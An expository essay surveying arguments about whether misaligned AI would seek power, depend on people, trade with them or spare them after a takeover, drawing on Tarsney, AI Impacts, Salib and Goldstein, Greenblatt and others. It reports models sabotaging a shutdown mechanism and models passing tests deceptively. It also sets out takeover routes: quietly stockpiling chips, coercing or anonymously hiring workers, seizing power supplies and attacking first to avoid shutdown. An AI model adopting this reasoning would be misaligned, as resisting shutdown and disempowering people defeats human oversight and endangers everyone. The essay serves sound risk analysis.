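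The two disagree because they allow the agent to care about different things. Tarsney's version of the choice treats being dead and sitting idle as the same outcome, whereas Sia might strongly prefer one to the other. If an AI's goal concerns something out in the world, such as solved problems or manufactured paperclips, Tarsney's treatment seems more natural. It also has implications for how most such agents would behave, but only when surviving requires them to give up almost nothing. Survival and resources can be irrelevant to an agent whose goal is an errand. Gallow's example is an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, so stopping to hoard anything would delay the delivery.

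However, the bias Sia confirms most clearly is towards keeping desires, and he acknowledges that an agent with this bias may resist being shut down for retraining. Bostrom's list includes goal preservation, but in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require it. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't then failing to pursue any of its goals. A defender can answer that the agent decides while it still has the goal, and that Sia's comparison of the three worlds takes place at that moment.

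### When there is no telling which option gives more power

Tarsney asks when the usefulness of power makes an agent's behavior predictable. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of *lotteries*, meaning sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some extra ones, a randomly generated agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position improves on the second in every direction, as it might by providing more money or compute, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept a small risk to get there.

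Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking can settle all of these cases without more information about the agent's goals. In a version of his proof with ten possible outcomes, an agent can choose between two kinds of influence. A *veto* lets it rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. A *boost* lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 3/12 and leaves each of the others at 1/12.

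| Agent | Expected value with the veto | Expected value with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

An agent that is easy to please takes the veto, since it only has to avoid one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please takes the boost. Neither option simply gives more power than the other, and someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals can't tell which it will choose.

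Near-absolute power removes most of this difficulty. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would get a value of 1 in both rows of the table, and no position could be better for it. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence predicts more about AI systems with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may predict little if future AI systems have many rivals, as people do now, and seeking power is dangerous and rules out things like a quiet life.

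Even then, an agent's willingness to gamble depends on what it already has. Suppose the agent that is hard to please can keep its boost, worth 1/4 as much to it as absolute power, or attempt a takeover that would give it absolute power if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. On average, it gains by attempting the takeover if the chance of success is above 25%. The agent that is easy to please already has everything it wants from its veto, so it wouldn't accept any risk. An AI whose goals are easy to satisfy within limits that people set might therefore not try to take absolute power, even if it had a decent chance of succeeding.

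One agent can also have power without reducing another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking, so each has absolute power over the pizza and nobody has lost any. He expects power to become at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way, as people worry will happen with misaligned AI. But he leaves it to later work to identify when disempowering others would be a convergent goal.

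### Wild animals or domestic ones

The formal arguments mostly treat an AI's goals as unknown, but developers don't choose goals at random. Thorstad thinks this undermines any inference from what most possible goals favour. In his example, someone meets an old lady who needs help crossing the street, and could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. If a decent person's values were shuffled among those four acts, most of the results would favour a crime. But the person is decent because of their upbringing, not luck, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make them more likely to commit one.

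Training could fail to do for an AI what upbringing did for that person. Thorstad discusses an agent that learned to put a bucket over its head because it was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes, and another that learned to collect keys when it was meant to open chests. He accepts that such errors will continue, but these were simple systems, and none of the errors came close to a desire to disempower humanity. A slight misalignment, such as caring a little too much about people drinking green tea, would hardly lead to that desire. He also told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

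That answer is good evidence that language models understand what people mean, but weaker evidence of how they would act. In the shutdown experiment, some models interfered with the mechanism despite explicit instructions not to. Tarsney is unsure how hard alignment will turn out to be, but he thinks a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

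Dan Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, gives a different reason to expect selfish AI, one that doesn't assume random goals or perfect reasoning. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that selection acts on anything that varies, passes on its traits, and spreads more successfully with some traits than with others, and that AI systems fit this description. Companies and armies compete, so they will keep and copy the systems that win, which he expects to be those that replace people, deceive others and gain power. Systems with traits that helped them survive would become more common, even if none of them worked out that survival is useful.

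The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that AI development is closer to domestication. Selection in the wild has no aim, but breeders choose traits that suit people, and they can choose docility. Developers likewise decide which models to train further and which to release. Boudry and Friederich accept that this process meets a minimal definition of natural selection, but they argue that the more foresight guides it, the less reason there is to expect the selfishness of wild animals. They doubt that even ruthless competition between companies would necessarily produce such selfishness. They agree with Hendrycks, however, about "feral" AI systems, which reproduce and compete without human supervision.

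Domestication seems the better description as long as people decide which systems get copied. It works less well for traits that breeders can't see. A breeder can see that a dog bites, but a model that behaves well only during tests would pass them, and its developer would then copy it. Developers can also select for troublesome traits by accident. Customers want agents that keep working when something gets in the way, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did roughly that when the shutdown notice appeared.

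## The view that AI would need people too much to destroy them

An AI system that sought survival and resources would still run on machines that people power, repair and replace. Some writers conclude that it would have to keep people alive to keep itself running. They accept much of what Omohundro and Bostrom claim about instrumental goals but find it reassuring, because if survival is useful for almost any goal, an AI has reason not to destroy whatever it needs to survive.

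### Why killing everyone could be suicide

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, makes the case most directly in a blog post responding to Yudkowsky. He had said that losing a conflict with a powerful enough AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. AI Impacts points out that both sides can lose a conflict. GPUs last about five to seven years. Only a few companies handle each step in making the most advanced ones, and other companies have struggled to copy their methods because engineers learn much of the work through apprenticeship and never write it down. An AI that killed these engineers and the power-station crews would soon lose its electricity and, later, its chips.

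Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), compare AI's need for people with people's need for the plants that produce oxygen. They expect a superintelligence to recognise its dependence and try to preserve humanity, and they think a mutually beneficial relationship is more likely than competition. They acknowledge that a superintelligence might decide people were superfluous if everything from mining to cable-laying were fully automated. The comparison is less comforting than they intend, because people depend on plants but still clear forests and breed crops to suit themselves.

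Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, gives a different reason for thinking that an AI would need to be able to run without people before trying to destroy them. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), he writes that his team tried to work out how an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They concluded that this would be very hard, though not impossible, because people are so numerous and spread out. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of them would leave more than 800,000 alive. The AI would have to keep hunting down survivors while society collapsed. If it still needed human support to run, it might fail before it finished.

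### Testing the replacements

An AI might believe it could do all the necessary work itself. AI Impacts replies that it couldn't be confident of this without trying, even if it had robots as dexterous as people. Most people have hands capable of any manual skill, but they still have to learn each one.

Small chances of failure on many separate jobs add up to a large one. Suppose an AI has to do 100 jobs to keep its power and chips coming, and has a 99% chance of doing each one correctly without practice. If the chances are independent and a single failure would be fatal, its chance of surviving all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If practice raised its chance on each job to 99.9%, its chance of surviving all 100 would be about 90%. An AI with plans for the next thousand years would have good reason to practise before destroying people.

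People could see an AI practising the work it needs them for. AI Impacts thinks it would be much easier to notice that an AI was making semiconductors or maintaining its own electric grid than to tell whether it was lying about its goals. Richards and colleagues similarly regard each major step towards full automation as a checkpoint where people could intervene. *One does not simply replace the humans*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, adds that replacing people would take long enough for other advanced AI systems to appear, and that some of them might defend people.

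But an AI might not need to hide its tests, because people would want them to succeed. A manufacturer would be glad to learn that robots could run its factory unaided. Cotra expects AI companies, chip manufacturers and their equipment suppliers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it. One reader of the LessWrong post replies that an unfriendly AI would willingly cooperate with people on such projects, checking at every step whether it could manage without them.

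A checkpoint also protects people only if someone is willing to stop there. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) doubts that governments could hold back automation for long. He argues that if one American state used regulation to keep robots out, the factories would move to a neighboring state, and that a country that refused robots would fall behind one that accepted them. Visible tests would therefore help most if people already suspected the AI and could agree to give up the profits from automation.

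### How long the chips would last

How quickly an AI would run down without people depends partly on how fast its chips wear out. Suppose chips last six years on average, nobody makes new ones, and a working chip is equally likely to fail in any month, whatever its age. The share still working after *t* years is then:

share left = e^(−t/6)

Half the chips remain after about 4.2 years and 19% after ten. After twenty years, fewer than 4% are left.

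Real chips would not follow this curve exactly. If old chips fail more often than new ones, the supply could run out sooner. For instance, if every chip lasted exactly six years and the stock contained an even mix of ages, half would be gone after three years and all after six. But an AI could make its hardware last longer by storing spare chips, stripping parts from dead servers, or running its hardware more lightly.

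More efficient software could also let the remaining working chips run more copies. If chips failed at the constant rate assumed above, an AI could keep the number of copies steady by improving its efficiency by about 18% a year. Cotra expects such improvements to run out eventually, but an AI might accept having fewer copies for a time. If it could get by on a tenth of its original chips, it could last nearly 14 years without any gain in efficiency.

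An AI that planned to kill everyone would still have to secure its electricity beforehand, but it might have years afterwards to learn to make chips. A commenter on *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, the LessWrong version of the AI Impacts post ("TAI" stands for transformative AI), makes a similar point about repairing and expanding automated industry. This weakens the claim that an AI would have to test everything first, because failing at one of the 100 jobs isn't fatal if there is time to try again.

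Those years might not be enough. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, discuss what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies might already have trained AI systems on the missing knowledge, or that the systems might learn well enough to recover it by trial and error.

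### Working for an AI

An AI that still needed workers could wait until it no longer needed them. It would lose little by waiting if its goals were long-term and nobody was about to shut it down. It could also use the time to prepare to run without people. A commenter on the AI Impacts post suggests imagining how an AI might do this with the influence of a finance chief at a medium-sized technology company. Such an AI could probably stockpile spare chips, or pay for a data centre with its own power supply, without anyone finding the purchases odd.

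If waiting were too risky, an AI might take control and keep the workers it needed. AI Impacts accepts that an AI could enslave people with the right skills, or persuade them to help, until it had learned those skills itself. But AI Impacts thinks this would be much harder than winning over a small group of the AI's choosing, because the necessary workers are scattered across the world.

The Existential Risk Observatory, in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), answers that conquerors seldom need to kill many people. It cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 of the Netherlands' 9 million people (about 0.01%) and led the country to surrender. One surrender is weak evidence for how humanity would respond to an AI, but it shows how an attacker can gain control of a country while leaving almost all its workers alive. After that, the Observatory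 argues, an AI could take its time and cause extinction by any method it liked. The AI might not need force at the start either, because it could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people, who might never find out who their employer was.

Cotra and Lee consider a more elaborate arrangement, in which people wearing cameras and earpieces do the physical work while an AI supplies most of the expertise and tells them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

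Cotra and Lee disagree about how many workers an AI would need. Cotra thinks a few thousand might be enough if millions of robots did most of the physical work. Lee's first estimate is tens of millions, though he isn't sure of the figure. He points out that a robot that does 99% of a job still needs a person nearby for the rest, and the jobs are spread all over the world. A mine in Chile needs someone on site, and other people have to climb telephone poles and lay cables in crawl spaces. The number matters because an AI could more easily coerce a few thousand people, or find that many volunteers, than control tens of millions.

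Even Lee's first estimate would leave most people without this kind of protection. Fifty million workers would be about 0.6% of a population of eight billion. They would need farmers, doctors and teachers too, so the true number would be larger, but an AI could still keep everyone it needed alive while vast numbers of other people died.

Plentiful work would not be a sign that AI would keep needing people, either. Binder expects that, early in an industrial explosion, more people might work in factories, helping to build the robots and machinery. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because those who had done the other nineteen could move to the one that remained. People could be fully employed until shortly before AI took over the last tasks.

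### When people stop being useful

Yudkowsky and Soares expect this dependence to end. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that including people would hardly ever be the best way for a superintelligence to solve a problem. A chess player working with an AI beats a person playing alone but loses to the AI playing alone. Doctors who use AI to diagnose patients often do worse than the AI by itself. If a superintelligence wanted a variety of opinions, it could design many kinds of AI minds that differ from one another more than people do.

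These examples all concern thinking, whereas the suicide argument mostly concerns physical work. They don't show how soon robots could repair a power line. But Yudkowsky and Soares only need to claim that machines will eventually do physical work better than people too, and the writers who stress AI's dependence on people mostly allow for that. Another page of the book's online material, *Why did you pick this setup?*, describes a future in which things go mostly fine until an ordinary Tuesday, when AI systems become able to do without people by working together.

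The earlier inequality for resisting shutdown, spV > c + d, helps to explain why AI systems might turn on people once they no longer need human labour. If we apply it to killing people, the loss of their labour adds to c, the cost to the AI, but not to d, the weight the AI gives to people's lives and wishes. As robots take over the work, c falls. An AI that had held back only because of that cost would then have no reason to, so its dependence on people would have delayed the killing but not prevented it.

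Needing people for now wouldn't give an AI a reason to leave them in charge. The people who run the power stations are also best placed to cut the power. An AI trying to avoid being shut down would have more reason to control them if it couldn't replace them.

A fast takeoff would shorten the time before an AI could manage without people. Suppose it would first need ten years of research at human speed, then two years of construction. If it did the research ten times faster, the total would fall from twelve years to three. At a hundred times faster, the total would still be about 2.1 years, because construction would still take two. Faster thinking would help further only if it led to faster ways of building. Cotra suggests that a superintelligence might direct laboratory work on tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, which could let it do without much of today's industry.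 A fast takeoff would also give people less time to recognise a checkpoint and agree on how to respond.

The suicide argument doesn't apply to an AI that gives no weight to the distant future. An AI that cares only about this week loses nothing by its own standards if its chips fail in six years. AI Impacts acknowledges this but argues that such an AI would have less reason to gather resources or kill everyone. That seems right for an AI with a routine task to finish, but less so for one whose short-term goal is itself destructive, such as winning a war this month. AI Impacts also notes that some people commit murder-suicide, so intelligence alone doesn't rule out an AI doing the same.

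An AI could also destroy itself by mistake. A commenter on the LessWrong version imagines a successor to ChaosGPT, an AI agent that someone set up in 2023 with the goal of destroying humanity. The successor plays the villain without thinking through the consequences, and seizes enough computing, communications and power to do terrible damage. When it later needs maintenance, it tries to call the engineers and nobody answers. Needing people would give such a system a good reason to hold back, but only if it realized this before it acted.

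## The view that trade would serve AI better than conflict

An AI that could manage without people might still gain by trading with them because of comparative advantage, and some people see this as a reason to trust powerful AI. A stronger version adds that fighting uses up resources and an AI might lose, so an AI with property to protect would rather trade.

### Hamburgers and cat videos

The post *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. The AI has an *absolute advantage* in both because it uses less energy. But the AI gives up four hamburgers for each video it makes, and the person gives up only one, so the person has the *comparative advantage* in videos.

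Suppose a person gives an AI one video in exchange for two hamburgers. The person uses 10,000 joules to make the video and gets two hamburgers that would have taken them 20,000 joules to make. The AI uses 10 joules to make the hamburgers and gets a video that would have taken it 20. Any exchange rate between one and four hamburgers per video would leave both better off.

The same post explains why this shouldn't reassure anyone. Buying a video saves the AI 10 joules, but if it took the person's 10,000 joules it could make 500 videos. The post argues that if the person could make a hundred videos a day and the universe would last only one day, the AI would try to seize the energy even with a one in fifty thousand chance of success. That figure is too low if a failed attempt would end the trade. A hundred purchases save the AI 1,000 joules, enough for 50 videos, while the stolen energy would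 make 50,000. The attempt would need a better than one in a thousand chance of success to be worthwhile, which is still very low.

The odds the AI needs change much more if it has something of its own to lose. If it owned as much energy as the person and would forfeit all of it in a failed attempt, it would need a slightly better than even chance of success to justify trying. The AI's own property accounts for nearly all of that threshold, since trade adds only the equivalent of 50 videos to the 50,000 it could already make.

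### What an AI could lose by fighting

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, expects misaligned AI systems to have a lot to lose. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he predicts that they will campaign for legal rights instead of trying to overthrow human institutions by force. An AI with legal rights could exchange its labour for property, and he thinks people might well be better off from trading with it. On this view, misaligned goals don't by themselves make a takeover worthwhile, since an AI that wanted paperclips could buy a paperclip factory.

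As in Tarsney's takeover example, whether it would do better to fight depends on what it already has, but a war would also destroy some of what the two sides were fighting over. Suppose an AI lawfully holds a share *x* of the world's resources and would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would destroy a share *k* of everything. If the winner takes what is left and the loser gets nothing, the AI gains on average by fighting only when:

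p(1 − k) > x

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives an example in which humans and AI each have a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of all resources. Each side can expect an average of 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each more than that.

A stronger AI doesn't necessarily have more reason to fight, because it would probably be richer too. If it already owned 99% of everything, a war that destroyed 2% would leave it poorer even if it were certain to win. But peace doesn't guarantee people a comfortable share. An AI with a 90% chance of winning a war that destroyed 20% of everything could expect 72% from fighting, so it would reject any deal that gave it less. People could expect only 8% from fighting, so they might have to accept little more than that.

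The inequality also assumes that both sides would keep the deal. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think the two sides wouldn't do so under current law.

### Property and contracts for AI systems

Today an AI system is its developer's property. The company may delete or retrain it, and the police and courts would back the company. Salib and Goldstein argue that a company would want to delete or retrain even a moderately misaligned system, because every hour the system spends on its own goals is an hour the company could have sold. The system would therefore have reason to attack first. In their model, each side chooses between attacking and leaving the other alone. Shutdown and retraining count as attacks by people, and an attack by the AI is anything that would permanently stop people from pursuing their goals. In each cell of the payoff table, the first number is the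 AI's payoff and the second is people's.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and so do people. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though they would have had 3,000 each if both had held back. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't change the outcome, because it already expects to be shut down.

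Some people propose giving AI systems a right not to be deleted. In the model, this raises what an obedient AI gets from 0 to 1,500, while people still make it work for them and get 3,500. The AI would then rather obey than fight, which would get it 1,000. But the result is fragile, because if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people couldn't give the AI the 1,000 it needs and still keep the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, since people would lose something every time they kept it. A peace treaty wouldn't work either, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, there would be no court left to sue in.

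Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some compute to use as it liked, and a court could easily handle a dispute of that size. In their model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals both have earned more than the 5,000 they could have got by attacking. Each side then does best to trade if it expects the other to trade, but to attack first if it expects an attack. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*. Salib and Goldstein think people could show they intended to trade by granting AI systems these rights early, while doing so still meant giving something up.

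The payoffs are only illustrative, but the model also makes the questionable assumption that an attack yields 5,000 in total, however much the attacker has already earned. A real AI would presumably keep the compute it had bought. Past deals would then give it no reason to refrain from attacking, so trade would deter it only if, at every point, it expected at least 1,667 more deals.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more deals. That is true only if the discounting is slight. If each deal has a probability *q* of being the last, the AI can expect 1/*q* deals worth 3 each. Their total value is more than the 5,000 it would get by attacking only if *q* is below 0.06%. At one deal a day, that means about a 20% chance each year that trade will end. If the AI thought the chance was higher, it would do better on average to attack.

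Evidence from human conflicts gives the proposal some support. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have historically traded. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But neither case involved a group that could do all the other's work at a tiny fraction of the cost.

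Rights could also make an AI more dangerous by making it richer. Salib and Goldstein think this matters mainly for moderately powerful systems. People could still control weak systems, and a system strong enough to win easily would have no reason to respect anyone's rights. But a moderately powerful AI might use its profits to become that strong. They would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as requiring the AI to disclose how it uses its compute and not to improve itself without human oversight. An AI that owned property could be fined for breaking the rules, whereas one that expected to be deleted anyway would have nothing to lose. They also suggest a mechanism that people could trigger in an emergency to cripple the production of advanced chips, which would hurt an AI much more than it would hurt people.

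### What people would have to sell

People own things that an AI might want, such as computers and land, but they can sell each one only once. For trade to last, the AI would have to keep wanting their labour.

Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. It is better than people at everything, including repairing its own servers, but it can't use the same resources for repairs and for finding primes. Whether it would hire people depends on what it is short of. If it is short of chips, it would benefit from having people repair its servers, because they don't use up chips, and it can give them energy or medicines in return. But people compete with it for energy, which they need to live, and Salib and Goldstein accept that if energy is what it lacks, it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

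The hamburger example is a case of this second kind, because both sides need energy. A video is worth at most 20 joules to the AI, since it could make one itself with that much energy. A person uses 10,000 joules to make one. Someone who already has a supply of energy gains from the trade, but someone who had to buy energy from the AI couldn't afford to make a single video.

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, makes the same point about horses. The arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes that everyone's labour simply goes on existing, but it isn't always profitable to pay a horse enough hay to live on. There was probably still some job at which horses had a comparative advantage after the car arrived. That didn't mean the job would pay for their hay, and it doesn't mean a person's wages would cover food and rent. (How far wages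 would really fall is a separate question.)

Salib and Goldstein reply that a more powerful AI might end its energy shortage, for instance by building fusion plants, and then run short of chips instead. That might help for a while. But making and running more chips takes energy and land, so an AI that wanted as many chips as possible could compete with people for both.

The standard example also leaves out the energy the AI uses in dealing with a slow partner. Buying a video saves the AI 10 joules. If agreeing a price, waiting for the person and checking the work used 6 joules, the trade would still be worthwhile. If the AI then became ten times as efficient at making hamburgers and videos, buying a video would save it only 1 joule, and it would stop buying if dealing with the person still used 6. Salib and Goldstein expect the opposite trend, in which a more capable AI gains more by leaving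 minor jobs to people because its own time and equipment are worth more. They are right only if handing over a job uses less of the AI's scarce resources than doing the job would.

### Trading with someone who could take it all

The argument for trade assumes that the AI has to pay people at all. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* examines that assumption in David Ricardo's original theory of comparative advantage. In his example, England needs 220 hours of work to produce one unit each of cloth and wine, and Portugal needs 170. Each country compares trading with producing both goods for itself, and trades only if it would be better off. This comparison makes sense only if each country can refuse to trade and be left alone.

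A dictator of England who conquered Portugal would still want to give each country the work it was relatively best at. He could use comparative advantage to decide who should make the wine, but it wouldn't require him to pay the Portuguese or let them live. Horses were always in the position of the conquered Portuguese, because they never agreed to trade with their owners and couldn't opt out.

Yudkowsky's other comparison is with the conquest of the Americas. Europeans could have grown richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans, but their labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the Europeans than their land. A conqueror may not have to choose between the two, since some have taken both.

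Countries today mostly don't invade their trading partners. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* argues that this is because most of a country's value lies in its infrastructure and its people, and an invader would have to spend time and effort rebuilding the infrastructure and winning over the people. An invader also risks damage to itself, and its own public may object. But an AI that could build better factories than the ones it destroyed, and had no public to persuade, would have fewer reasons to hold back.

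Thompson (2025) uses a simple economic model to argue that an acquisitive superintelligence able to take everything would choose not to under surprisingly weak conditions. If people could flee to a rival superintelligence, competition would restrain both. A lone superintelligence would have an interest in keeping people productive, much as a king who expects to collect taxes next year leaves farmers their seed. If it had no long-term interest in them, people could still withhold future output until it gave them something in return. This answers the claim that power always leads to plunder. But all three mechanisms depend on people producing something the superintelligence wants, so they would not help people whose work was worth less to it than the land they lived on.

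People might also benefit from laws that AI systems wanted for their own reasons. If many AI systems traded with one another, they would probably want reliable courts and secure property. Seizing people's property would set an alarming precedent, particularly for older systems that expected newer ones to overtake them. But AI systems could agree to protect one another's property and nobody else's. European states made treaties among themselves while taking land in the Americas. A shared legal order would protect people only if the AI systems would lose more than they gained by excluding people.

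### What a fast takeoff would change

A balance of power protects both sides only while they expect it to last. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of winning a war today, that the chance will be 90% in a year, and that war would destroy 20% of all resources. People can expect 72% of the total by attacking now. If they wait, the AI will refuse any deal that gives it less than 72%, leaving them at most 28%. It could promise them more today, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. Salib and Goldstein call this a *Thucydides trap*, after the historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power.

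Economic growth could make waiting worthwhile. In this example, 28% of the future total would be worth more than 72% of today's if the total grew to more than about 2.6 times its present size. Salib and Goldstein argue that gains from trade can overcome the trap in this way. They concede that rapid self-improvement could suddenly change the payoffs and make people's promises to AI systems less believable, so they would not give AI systems a right to improve themselves. They would also withhold broad privacy rights, because an AI could use secrecy to develop new abilities, and because conflict is more likely when each side has to guess the other's strength.

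A fast takeoff would also leave less time for rival AI systems to appear. Salib and Goldstein model AI as a single player, which they think may be realistic. The first human-level system could run as millions of copies that shared the same goals and acted together, and its success might discourage investment in competitors. If it improved fast enough, later systems might never catch up. People would then have no rival system to flee to, and the AI could break the law without alarming trading partners of similar strength, since it would have none.

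Trade might also not last long enough to be worth protecting. At one deal a day, the 1,667 deals in Salib and Goldstein's model would take about four and a half years. They acknowledge that AI progress could eliminate some human comparative advantages within years, much faster than people usually retrain, though they hope new technology would help people adapt. An AI that expected to have no use for human labour in two years would have little reason to pass up a good opportunity to attack just to keep trading until then.

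Courts can't enforce an AI's contracts until the law recognises them, and Salib and Goldstein describe legal change as slow and laborious. If takeoff lasted only months, lawmakers would probably have to act before it began. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights might be hard to withdraw, but they would rather grant them too early than too late. They suggest granting them as soon as AI systems can reliably use them to their own benefit. Companies could still make the systems work without pay at that stage, so they would have a strong financial reason to oppose granting rights.

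## The view that AI could take over and still leave people alive

Trade protects people only while they have something to offer. Some researchers think many people could survive a takeover even when they no longer do, because a superintelligence could spare them while giving up almost nothing and might have some slight reason to do so. They don't think this makes a takeover acceptable. They accept that misaligned AI might seize power and that billions of people might die, but they doubt that everyone would die.

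In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems took over, about 50% of people now alive would die on average, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. These are personal judgements on what he calls a very speculative topic, and he describes the notes as low-effort. The 50% is an average over futures in which everyone dies, hardly anyone dies, or the toll is somewhere in between.

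His figures depend on his definitions. He would count people as killed if an AI rewired their brains to make them approve of it. He defines extinction as every human dying because of the takeover and within 300 years of it.

### Three causes of death

An AI might kill people to seize power or to hold on to it. Like Christiano, Greenblatt expects a weaker AI to kill more people. Failed attempts could also kill many people before one succeeded. On the other hand, an AI might want human allies for a while. In his replies to readers, Greenblatt adds that coups usually kill only a small share of a country's population. The readers answer that coup leaders want people to rule over, or at least want to avoid sanctions, and an AI may care about neither. One reader also sees a tension, because an AI could most easily spare people if it became overwhelmingly powerful very quickly, but Greenblatt is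 among those who find such a sudden takeoff least plausible. He replies that an AI could also build up control slowly, and that killing people along the way might only provoke a stronger response.

Industrial expansion could kill people as a side effect, for instance by overheating the planet. Greenblatt thinks it would kill everyone if the AI had no reason to prevent that. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small reason, and about an 80% chance that a small reason would be enough. Multiplying the two gives a 68% chance that people would survive the expansion, which he rounds to 70%. He then raises this slightly, because the AI might care about people a great deal or might not want rapid growth.

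An AI might also want to do something terrible to people. Human beings appear throughout its training, so it could end up with strange preferences about them. Or it might harm them to carry out a threat against someone else. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people alive now.

| Cause | Average share of people killed | Chance that many die | Chance of extinction |
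|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing or keeping power | 25% | not given | 5% |
| Industrial expansion | 30% | 25% | 15% |
| A wish to harm people | not given | 8% | 4% |

The figures for seizing power exclude futures in which industry causes extinction. If the causes were otherwise independent, the chance of avoiding extinction from all of them would be 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.96, or about 78%. The chance of extinction would then be about 22%, close to Greenblatt's 25%. He estimates that an average of 35% of people die in the other 75% of futures, which adds about 26 percentage points and brings the expected share of people killed to roughly half. He later became a little more pessimistic and put the chance of industrial expansion killing more than half of humanity at perhaps 35%.

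### What sparing people would cost

For a patient AI that plans to expand across the universe, the main drawback of sparing people would be delay. The universe's expansion is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so an AI that sets out later can colonise fewer of them. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually obtain.

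The AI could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, then slow down while it moved people into them. Keeping Earth habitable would take longer, but Greenblatt thinks the AI would still probably give up less than a billionth of its resources. It could give up even less by scanning people's brains and running them as software, known as *uploads*, which he thinks might take around a trillionth. So an AI that cared only slightly about people might boil the oceans and still keep them alive somewhere.

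Saving people from the effects of an AI's industry would take at most a billionth of its resources, so an AI willing to give up a millionth would be offering at least a thousand times what is needed. The same concern would do little to stop it from killing people to seize power. If killing them raised its chance of a successful takeover by one percentage point, sparing them would be like giving up 1% of everything it hoped to win, which is ten thousand times the millionth it was willing to give up. Greenblatt therefore expects slight concern to prevent many deaths from industry but few deaths from conflict.

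He lists some exceptions even for industry, including impatience. An AI that valued each year 1% less than the year before would lose about 0.08% of what it cared about if everything were delayed by a month. That is more than 800,000 times a billionth, so the argument could fail even for an AI that wasn't impatient by human standards. But Greenblatt points out that an impatient AI would have less reason to attempt a takeover, especially a slow one, and would be more willing to accept a deal.

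An AI could give up much more by protecting people if it were racing another AI. Suppose two equal rivals are each doubling their industry every month, and one pauses for a month to protect people. It ends up with a third of the total instead of half. Greenblatt expects this to be a problem only if the rivals can't agree to slow down together, but it is one reason Christiano worries about wars between AI systems.

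An AI might also care slightly about people but never act on it. People and organisations are very bad at acting on tiny goals unrelated to the rest of their work, however little effort those goals would take. Greenblatt thinks an AI managing a vast industrial expansion might do better, and considers this failure plausible but unlikely.

### Seventy-seven dollars

Yudkowsky measures the cost of sparing people in sunlight. If Earth has radius *r* and lies at distance *d* from the Sun, it intercepts this share of the Sun's output:

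πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)²

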